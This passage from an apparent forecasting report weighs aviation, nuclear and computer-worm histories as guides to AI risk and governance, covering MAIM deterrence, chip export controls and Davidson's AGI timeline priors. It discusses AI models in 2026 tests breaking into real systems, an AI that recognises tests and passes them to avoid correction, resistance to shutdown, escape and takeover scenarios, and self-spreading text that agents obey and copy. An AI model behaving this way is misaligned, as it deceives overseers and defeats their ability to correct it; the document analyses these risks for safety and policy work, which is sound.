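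These failures were limited, and the industry survived them. The companies also told the public about them, which Boeing did not do with its simulator result. But no body like an air accident investigator had the power to examine every company's records and publish a common account. Four companies had the same general kind of failure within a few months. It isn't clear whether earlier warnings could have prevented the later cases, since some of the tests may have happened before anyone had disclosed a failure.

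OpenAI changed its procedures after a separate incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced a review before each wider use of a model, and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. This is the beginning of something like certification, though the company reviews itself.

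The setup errors are easy to find and fix. It is harder to find out why a model would treat signs of a real system as part of a simulation, and a developer who fixes only the network connection may leave that fault in place. De Havilland faced the same risk with the Comet. It used a ten-week pause to correct every fault it could imagine, but the third aircraft crashed 16 days after flights resumed.

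### Failures that allow no second try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI safety can't depend on learning from accidents. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they answer the question *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?* with "Yes." If a nuclear power plant explodes, people elsewhere can study what happened and do better. But they expect that an AI much more capable than humanity would kill everyone if it had the wrong goals and escaped control, leaving nobody to investigate.

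They accept that AI has some advantages over a reactor. Nobody can choose the laws of physics, but people who fully understood how an AI worked could choose much about how it thinks. Nobody has that understanding yet. AI might also help with the research, though they expect little from this because people have no good way to check its solutions.

A few of the ten differences they list between superhuman AI and nuclear weapons bear directly on learning from failure. Most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors, engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, and bombs don't make plans. Other differences, such as how quickly companies are expanding AI, make an accident more likely or leave less time to prevent one, but they don't determine whether anyone could learn from it.

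LeCun disagrees that a more intelligent system would try to take over. He thinks the desire to dominate evolved in social species, and he cites orangutans as clever animals that he believes lack it. He would also give AI fixed objectives that keep its output within guardrails. Others reply that an AI could resist correction without any desire to dominate, because almost any goal is harder to achieve if the system is switched off. The history of aviation can't settle this disagreement because aircraft don't have goals.

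The history of aviation is more useful for judging whether people will get enough warning. One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that weaker systems will fail first and visibly. The test incidents of 2026 are an example, since the models misbehaved, people found out, and at least one company changed how it trains and tests them. If AI improves gradually, developers could learn from each generation before building the next, and would have the lessons of all those earlier failures when they built the first superhuman system.

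However, lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. In the Comet's case, regulators had years of experience with unpressurised aircraft and applied many of the same rules to pressurised ones, including the rules on fatigue, but that experience did not include the kind of failure that destroyed Comets. De Havilland's test misled the company by accident, whereas an AI that could recognise a test and wanted to avoid correction would have a reason to pass it. Training might then remove only the bad behaviour that people can see.

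Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of a technology has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious fault that its tests miss. Over 20 generations of aircraft, we would expect about one failure like the Comet's, and engineers would learn from it. If such a fault were fatal to everyone, equally good engineers would have only about a 36% chance of getting through all 20 generations, because they would have to avoid the fault every time.

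This calculation doesn't show that AI faults will be fatal, or that the chance is 1 in 20. Gradual progress could make the chance much lower, especially if developers stop when they see a warning. LeCun's comparison is convincing for driverless cars and for most of the harm that today's chatbots can do. For superhuman AI, the comparison assumes that mistakes will stay small enough to learn from, which is the point in dispute.

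Researchers can at least test how well lessons carry over between existing systems. They could apply the corrections developers made to one generation of models, unchanged, to its successor and count how many still work. Relying on weaker models for warnings would look much less safe if most of the corrections failed. If most worked, that would be some reassurance about the next generation, though less about a system that can tell when it is being tested.

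## Learning from a history that happened once: nuclear weapons

Forecasters can learn from thousands of aviation accidents, but the atomic bomb was invented only once. Hatz finds that nuclear models nevertheless dominate proposals for governing AI's catastrophic risks. Forecasters have based AI forecasts on each stage of the nuclear history: the discovery of fission in 1938, the first bomb in 1945, the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, the arms race, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

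### From fission to the first bomb

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper and soon thought of the chain reaction that would make it possible. Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms at the end of 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, less than 12 years after Rutherford spoke. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the episode in *Superintelligence Strategy* when discussing superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work. The episode shows that an expert's dismissal can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens, because nobody keeps a list of the ideas that experts rightly dismissed.

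Szilard also tried to persuade other physicists to keep fission research secret from Germany, but according to Hatz, Grace found that his efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. This history gives little support to people who expect an AI developer to keep its methods secret while it works out how to make them safe. Ord expects AI ideas to leak even under security as strict as the Manhattan Project's, and rivals to stay close behind, so a developer that put off safety work until the last moment would have little time for it.

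The Manhattan Project is also the model for forecasts that governments will take over the most advanced AI work. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted some form of American government project by 2027 or 2028. That November, a commission that advises Congress recommended one. Private companies still ran the leading projects in December 2026, but Aschenbrenner's deadline had not yet passed.

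In 2019, Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* gave reasons to doubt the comparison. Physicists had done most of the necessary science before the project began in 1942. The goal was clear, and after the first test explosion everyone knew they had reached it. The war also brought the best scientists together under one employer with almost unlimited money. The point about money now looks weak, because the project cost about $30 billion in today's terms and AI companies spend far more than that each year. But AI experts still work for competing firms, and there is no agreed test for when a government AI project would be finished.

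Other critics think an AI Manhattan Project would be a mistake. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* summarises a game-theory paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who conclude that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose such a project. A forecaster shouldn't take these arguments as evidence that governments will hold back. The original Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, though Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one.

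### Attempts at international control

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His plan came from an earlier report by American officials and scientists, which proposed that an international body control the raw materials and do all the dangerous work itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode, the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its own bombs. The two sides haggled until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch plan*.

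*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical plans for international control of nuclear weapons could win broad support for a while. It lists a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics as conditions that help. For AI, this suggests that a shock could make strict international control possible for a few years before the usual rivalries return.

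A second forecast, that rivals will reject any deal that locks in one country's lead, assumes that the lead is large. The United States had such a lead in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. Hatz reports an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop weapons spreading further. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, so the Baruch Plan's failure may be a worse guide to their prospects than the treaty's success. Boudreaux still doubts that the two countries will agree until they share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

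The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman of OpenAI and António Guterres of the UN have both suggested a similar agency for AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

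The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, warns against expecting a quick result even if the comparison holds. The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after the first bomb. It was partly an American attempt to shape the new world order and draw attention to peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A forecaster who wanted to use that 12-year gap to predict when an AI agency will open would first have to decide which AI event corresponds to the first bomb, and that event may not have happened yet.

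### Deterrence by sabotage

After 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals until they had more than 60,000 warheads between them in the mid-1980s. People often forecast a similar race between the United States and China over AI. Hatz finds that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general technology, but accept that an arms race could develop over its military uses.

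By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither could win by striking first. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI counterpart, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The argument has four steps:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could soon dominate all the others.
2. Its rivals know this and can't rely on a promise that it won't.
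3. They can stop it, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, loosely guarded companies and a fragile supply of chips.
4. They would therefore sabotage the project, secretly at first, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles.

If every government expects this, none has much to gain by trying to get superintelligence first.

Critics have attacked most of these steps. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could get decisively ahead when the two are so close. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. In nuclear deterrence, the threatened punishment was far worse than holding back. *Against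 racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

The threat also requires governments to know how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. False alarms could be as dangerous as missed warnings. If one in 50 suspicious projects were a real attempt at superintelligence, and spies recognised 90% of the real ones but also misjudged 10% of the harmless ones, about five in six alarms would be false. Each false alarm could lead to an attack.

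In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. Even if a rival pressed on, they argue, the threat of attack would force it to spend money on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. They say their argument rests on the features of AI and the nuclear parallel only helps explain it. MAIM involves attacking a project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating afterwards as in nuclear deterrence.

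That reply answers several critics, but it also means that the success of nuclear deterrence is not evidence that MAIM would work. Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent, and Hendrycks and Khoja mention American action against Iran's. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. A computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials discussed attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964, but the United States didn't attack. These cases give more reason to expect sabotage of weaker countries than of China or the United States, although successful secret sabotage might never become public.

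Other strategists draw nearly the opposite advice from the same history. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors resilience and mutual restraint over threats of preventive war. MAIM, by contrast, depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. A forecaster who says only that "deterrence kept the peace" hasn't chosen between these policies.

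### Which difference breaks which forecast

Most differences between AI and nuclear weapons weaken only one or two of the forecasts drawn from the comparison, but critics often list them as if each one refuted the whole comparison.

| Difference | Forecast it breaks | Forecast it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs need scarce material, but anyone can copy software | A treaty will keep dangerous AI in a few countries | Only a few organisations will be able to train the most advanced models |
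| A bomb is one weapon, but AI has countless uses | Inspectors will easily tell peaceful work from military work | Rivals will race over particular AI weapons |
| Governments built the bomb, but companies build AI | Two governments will be able to settle the matter between themselves | Governments will try to control companies they think important to security |
| Everyone could see what the bomb did, but people dispute AI's danger | A shared shock will lead governments to seek control | Some governments will act on their own |

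*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) explains why AI can spread more easily than nuclear weapons. A country that helps another build a bomb has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists, and spies have a good chance of noticing. Once a company releases a model for download, little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply train away its safeguards. A forecast that only a handful of countries will have some dangerous AI ability could therefore fail within days of a single release or theft.

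Klyman and Piliero also think nuclear inspectors had an easier job because a power station can run without making bomb-grade material, while an AI that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Röhrlich partly disagrees, because most crises over nuclear proliferation were arguments about where peaceful use ended, and governments had to negotiate that line. So we should not expect AI inspectors to find a ready-made line, but governments could still agree on one.

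Private ownership was never much of an obstacle to nuclear control, because the United States put all fissile material under a government commission in 1946. But in 2023, companies worldwide built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A government could still take over its own AI companies, but that would disrupt their customers and wouldn't give it control of companies abroad. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to bind firms that stand to lose a lot of money from it.

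The last difference most weakens the forecast that a shock will lead to control. Zaidi and Dafoe, in an extract in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, note that the world had seen two ruined cities before it tried to control the bomb, and that later technologies may not cause such visible harm in time. The test incidents of 2026, in which AI models broke into real companies' systems, worried specialists but killed nobody. Even so, Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since several of them thought they couldn't stop it.

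A nuclear explosion is also hard to hide from other governments. American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the 1949 Soviet test within days. An AI breakthrough produces no fallout for other governments to detect, which is another problem for any policy that relies on seeing a rival's progress.

### How far chips play the part of uranium

Because software is hard to control, many people who want a treaty on AI would control the chips used to train it. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a leading model needs many thousands of them. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied how inspectors checked nuclear treaties, thinks checking an AI treaty could be no harder than checking a nuclear one if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods early. Other researchers warn that chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation.

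American policy already treats chips somewhat like nuclear material. But while a country can't build a bomb with uranium that stays abroad, a Chinese company can train a model on chips in another country by renting time on them over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it says the rule brings remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

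Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on an official scale of chip performance, about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also requires licences for many exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials think buyers may pass chips on.

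The same rule abolished the export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation that created the category. American export policy has therefore become stricter about the material while dropping a special control on the finished product, much like a nuclear policy that guarded enriched uranium but had no specific rule for bombs.

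Withholding chips also has a weaker effect than withholding uranium, because a country can't build a bomb without fissile material, while a company with fewer chips may just need longer to train a model.

Better algorithms will weaken any fixed limit on chips. If they cut the number of chips needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, then in three years 760 chips could do what takes about 20,000 today. Better bomb designs also use less material, but physics sets a minimum. The case for limiting chips is therefore much stronger as a way for a few governments to slow their rivals for some years than as a way to keep a dangerous ability scarce for decades, as they did with the bomb.

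Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, makes this dependence on conditions explicit. The report, published by the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and says when each history would apply:

- If AI could do serious and widespread harm, takes large resources, and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor, parts of the nuclear model may work, including something like the IAEA.
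- If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies that set standards, as they did with the internet.
- If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, genetic engineering is a better guide. Biologists agreed in the 1970s to pause some experiments until they had written safety rules.

In the third case, Vermeer warns against following the example of encryption, because American export controls failed to stop the software from spreading and put national security in conflict with business interests. He also doubts that a pause on AI research would hold unless researchers first agreed about the risks, as the biologists had.

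AI can meet the first set of conditions and, soon after, the third. Training a new model may take a very large data centre, but Klyman and Piliero observe that many models just one generation behind the most advanced are free to download. An agency like the IAEA might be able to supervise the data centre, but it would be too late to prevent the downloads.

### Forecasts that failed in both directions

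People who lived through the nuclear age were often wrong about what would happen next. Vermeer recalls that some American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly on the bomb indefinitely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, but it took four. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

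Later forecasts erred in the other direction. In December 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, and called this a certainty. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that in the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". At most seven had them by 1975. Only ten countries have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, has since given them up.

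Kennedy and Snow each attached a condition to their forecasts that people often leave out when quoting them. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and feared what would happen without one. Snow was describing a future in which governments reached no agreement and the arms race accelerated. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests above ground in August 1963, so later events were not a clean test of either forecast.

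Kennedy's forecast is hard to score, because the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have prevented what he feared. Snow's forecast did worse. The ban still allowed underground tests, the arms race went on, and China had the bomb within the six years he had given it. Most of the condition he attached to his forecast was therefore met, but nobody used a nuclear weapon in war during the ten years it covered. The danger may have been real, but Snow had no good reason to call the outcome certain.

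These cases are too few to show whether nuclear experts were usually too hopeful or too gloomy, and people remember them because the predictions were so wrong. But they do show that someone can know a technology well, as Groves did, and still be bad at predicting what other countries will do with it.

### Near misses

The outcome could also have been different. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

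It is hard to say how close either event came to nuclear war. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and they might have doubted an attack with only five missiles. If there were ten such incidents and each had a 5% chance of leading to war, the world had a 60% chance of getting through them all. If each had a 20% chance, it had only an 11% chance. The fact that somebody stopped every incident in time suggests that the safeguards were better than they looked, although in some incidents the safeguard was one officer's temperament.

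### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Nuclear weapons were last used in war in August 1945. The record since then has a survivorship bias, as does humanity's record of no extinctions, because nobody would be here to report a war that had killed everyone. This bias weakens the argument, made by some people, that the record is evidence that humanity can live with dangerous technologies, and so probably with AI.

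A forecaster in 1945 might have thought the yearly chance of all-out nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1% (a safe world) or 2% (a dangerous one). The chance of 81 years without such a war is 92% in the safe world and 19% in the dangerous one. After 81 years without one, the forecaster should use Bayes' rule to lower the probability of being in the dangerous world from 50% to 17%.

That calculation assumes that someone would be alive to see either result. Suppose instead that only half of all-out wars would leave people able to study the record. Out of 100 dangerous worlds, 19 would avoid war, and about 40 of the other 81 would still have such people. About a third of the dangerous worlds with survivors would then have a clean record, compared with 96% of safe worlds. This makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety, and the less likely people are to survive a war, the weaker that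 evidence becomes.

| Share of wars that would leave people to study the record | Probability of the dangerous world after 81 years without war |
|---|---|
| All | 17% |
| Half | 25% |
| One in ten | 42% |
| None | 50% |

In the last row the forecaster has learned nothing, because anyone who looked would see the same thing in both worlds.

The first good reply to this is that the last row is far too pessimistic for nuclear war. Most realistic nuclear wars would leave many survivors, and a single bomb on a city would leave nearly everyone in the world alive to record it. Survivor bias therefore can't explain why nobody has dropped a nuclear bomb on a city since Nagasaki.

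Some philosophers also reject the method behind the lower rows. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed being hit, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Our survival may likewise be evidence that the danger was lower, and if so, the forecaster can use the full drop to 17%. Philosophers still disagree about this.

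On the ordinary calculation, the record is strong evidence against very high risks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% a year, the world would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of avoiding one for 81 years. The record is much less informative about smaller risks. At 1% a year, there would be a 44% chance of 81 years without a nuclear war, but another 81 years would probably bring one.

In forecasts about AI, survivor bias matters more for disasters that would leave fewer people alive. It hardly weakens a forecast about cyberattacks, which leave plenty of witnesses. Someone who argues that humanity will survive superintelligence because it survived nuclear weapons has to allow for this bias and explain why the two dangers should have similar odds.

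### What a single history can still offer

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that having only one case is a problem, and Ord adds that we can't rerun history to see what else might have happened. Hatz still defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons, because researchers use the comparison for purposes that don't require AI to follow the same course.

Nuclear history gives forecasters concepts with exact meanings, which help them say where AI differs. Hatz describes a model that combines the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In this model, spending more on safety could increase the danger, because developers who felt safer released immature systems sooner. Nuclear history supplied the arms-race half of the model, but could not have shown this result on its own.

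Nuclear history also supplies warnings, such as Ord's about secrecy, and ideas that would otherwise sound too extreme to discuss. The United States shared the idea of electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, because each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure. Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China could share AI safety technology for the same reason. Jeffrey Ding, whose study Hatz reviews, found that such sharing becomes harder as the technology gets more complex, because engineers must work closely together and may reveal secrets.

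Hatz reviewed how 43 works use nuclear history, but she did not test whether their advice or predictions were correct. An idea can be worth discussing even if it has little chance of being adopted, as was true of the Baruch Plan. Early works in the review looked mostly at the 1940s, while recent ones look more at inspections and treaties. Hatz suggests that AI may change too quickly for researchers to keep up with which comparison fits.

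## Turning several histories into a probability

Forecasters have only one history of the atomic bomb, but they can combine several histories of networked computers. For example, they could use these to estimate the probability that a self-spreading attack through AI agents will disrupt organisations in at least ten countries by the end of 2028. The attack could be text that agents obey and copy, or malicious software that uses a model to break into one machine after another.

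The wording matters because a similar event has already happened. According to a CNN story carried by the California television station KEYT, a Russian-speaking criminal used several AI tools in January 2026 to hack more than 600 devices in over 55 countries. That is far more than ten countries, but the attack doesn't count because a person ran it and the story doesn't describe it copying itself.

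### Four histories and their weights

The forecaster lists source histories, rates each from 0 to 10 for similarity to today's AI agents, and notes whether it included a major outbreak. The ratings here are illustrative.

| Source history | Similarity | Outbreak? | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked Unix machines, 1988 | 6 | Yes | Machines trusted one another by default |
| Windows, 1999–2004 | 7 | Yes | Millions of machines shared the same flaws |
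| Smartphones after 2004 | 5 | No | A few companies controlled what could spread |
| Connected devices, 2016 | 8 | Yes | Machines ran unattended, and owners rarely updated them |

The last row refers to Mirai, a program that spread by itself among home routers, cameras and video recorders, trying a short list of factory-set passwords on each. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. In October 2016 attackers used infected devices to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic, and people in North America and Europe had trouble reaching Twitter, Netflix and many other sites. Counting Mirai as a "yes" is reasonable, although most of the disruption came from attacks that people ordered after the program had spread.

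The histories with an outbreak have ratings of 6, 7 and 8, which add up to 21. All four ratings add up to 26, so the weighted share is 21/26, or 81%.

That figure depends heavily on judgment. AI agents mostly run on models from a few companies, which can filter messages and repair flaws centrally, much as phone companies could. A forecaster who gives this similarity more weight might rate smartphones 9 instead of 5, which lowers the result to 70%. The "yes" for 1988 is also doubtful, because the internet was still largely American and Morris's worm can hardly have disrupted organisations in ten countries. Changing that answer to "no" lowers the original 81% to 58%.

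The 81% is only a starting point, because no one has shown that a weighted share of this kind works as a probability. In Green and Armstrong's experiment with disguised conflicts, pooling everyone's analogies gave less accurate forecasts than using each expert's closest one.

### Outbreaks that never happened

The list contains three outbreaks and one non-event, partly because outbreaks are easier to remember. An outbreak has a name, a date, victims and usually an investigation. When nothing spreads, nobody writes a history, so people who look up the history of worms mostly find outbreaks. Phones are an exception because researchers had published predictions that failed.

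Connected cars are a good example of a forgotten non-event. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over a mobile network and warned that a worm could spread from car to car. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, the mobile operator blocked the route, and no such worm appeared. Tens of millions of nearly identical game consoles have also been online since the 2000s without a major outbreak. If the forecaster gives each of these two cases a rating of 5 and adds them to the original list, the total rises to 36 and the share falls to 21/36, or 58%.

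A forecaster can reduce this bias by listing the kinds of networked device, perhaps every kind that sold more than ten million, before looking up what happened to each. The search may also turn up forgotten outbreaks, such as WannaCry, which disrupted organisations in about 150 countries in 2017. Adding it with a rating of 7 raises the figure from 58% to 65%.

### From "ever" to "by 2028"

These percentages are the share of histories in which an outbreak happened at any time, so a forecaster who used only them would have to give the same answer for 2028 as for 2050.

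To get a date, the forecaster divides the old interval by the speed-up factor, k. Suppose the old interval is the 18 years from the IBM PC in 1981 to the start of the Windows worm years in 1999. Suppose also that AI agents date from spring 2023, when programs such as Auto-GPT made them popular.

| k | Predicted outbreak |
|---|---|
| 1 | Spring 2041 |
| 2 | Spring 2032 |
| 4 | Late 2027 |
| 8 | Mid-2025 |

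If the forecaster thought these four values equally likely, the 81% would split into four parts of about 20 percentage points each. No outbreak came in mid-2025, so that part is ruled out, leaving about 80 points: 20 for late 2027, 41 for the two later dates, and 19 for no outbreak. The chance of an outbreak by the end of 2028 is therefore about 20 out of 80, or 25%. Starting from 58% instead of 81% gives 17%.

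Beliefs about k can matter more than the choice of histories. If the forecaster had put half the weight on a k of 4 and split the rest equally among the other three values, the 81% would have become 47% instead of 25%.

This calculation still treats each k as if it fixed the date exactly. Giving every year some chance of an outbreak would be more realistic, and work on a different question already provides a method for that.

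### Davidson's method

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most explicit use of reference classes to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and knew only how much effort people were putting into it and that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

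Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains that the method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson began with a rule the mathematician Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After N sunrises and no failures, the answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had seen one extra success and one extra failure. This prevents a few observations from producing certainty. A forecaster who forgot smartphones and remembered only three outbreaks in three histories would get 80% from Laplace's rule instead of 100%.

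By the end of 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next year was 1/66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%. Davidson rejected the rule because it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten.

His solution was to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, which he called the first-trial probability. If it is 1/a, then after n failures the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(a + n). This is the version he mainly used, which gives the starting assumption the weight of one imaginary success. To find the chance of success within m more trials, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failing each time and subtracts the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

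chance of success = 1 − (a + n − 1)/(a + n + m − 1)

With n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives these results:

| First-trial probability | Years of research needed for an even chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.5% |

The choice of starting probability therefore matters more than the record of failure. If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. Anyone who thought AGI very unlikely by 2036 on these grounds must have assumed at the start that it would take centuries.

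Davidson used four reference classes to choose a value for *a*. He considered the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, then lowered his estimate because a list of successes leaves out failures. The others included technologies that transformed work and society, and other ambitious technologies that people were trying to build in 2020.

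The fourth class, notable mathematical conjectures, had the best data. Mathematicians solved about one in 170 open conjectures each year. But Davidson gave this class the least weight because he doubted that proving a conjecture was much like building AGI. He found no useful formula for combining the four classes and settled on a probability of about 1/300, with a preferred range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

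He then tried other definitions of a trial. Research effort and computing power were growing quickly, so defining trials by these instead of by years gave more trials before 2036 and raised the estimate. His final figure was about 8%, though he thought reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18%.

### How newer evidence overtook it

Davidson deliberately left out how close AI systems were to AGI and how quickly they were improving. He acknowledged that some people would consider this the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought leaving it out made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI.

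Leaving it out now has the opposite effect. By the end of 2026, there have been 70 failures and ten years remain until 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula gives 2.6%, down from 4.2%. The formula counts the six years that brought ChatGPT, working agents and gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad as six more failures.

Other forecasts have moved the other way, toward earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, reports that the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it.) The 2033 median puts the chance of AGI by 2036 above 50%, compared with Davidson's 8%, although Metaculus's definition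 is easier to meet than many others. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

The review also gives reasons to distrust the new dates. Nobody can check how accurate AGI forecasters are, because AGI hasn't arrived. Experts have tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, and 2047 was 24 years after the survey that produced it. When the surveyors asked about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116. Sarma and colleagues therefore have little confidence in any particular year, though they consider the shift towards earlier dates a robust signal. They think historical analogies have limited value for something unprecedented, but they see Davidson's method as a useful check on models that may all share the same mistakes.

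Some developers plan for powerful AI without a precise date for its arrival. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say Google DeepMind finds it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They give this as a reason to prefer safety methods that they could apply quickly. They also assume that AI's abilities won't jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually. A company can plan around "plausible", but nobody can score it as a forecast because it doesn't give a probability.

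### Adding evidence about the case itself

Davidson's formula gives a second starting figure for the worm question. By the end of 2026, AI agents have existed for about four years without an outbreak, and two years remain. If we treat the 18-year interval as the time needed for an even chance of an outbreak, then a is 19 and the chance of one by the end of 2028 is 8%. The chance rises to 13% with a k of 2 and 19% with a k of 4. The earlier calculation gave 17% or 25%, depending on the list of histories. A starting figure of 20% is reasonable, if slightly high.

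The forecaster then adjusts the probability for what researchers have learned about AI agents themselves. The simplest way is to convert it to odds, so a 20% chance becomes odds of 1 to 4. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster estimates how many times more likely it would be if an outbreak were coming by 2028 than if it weren't, and multiplies the odds by that number.

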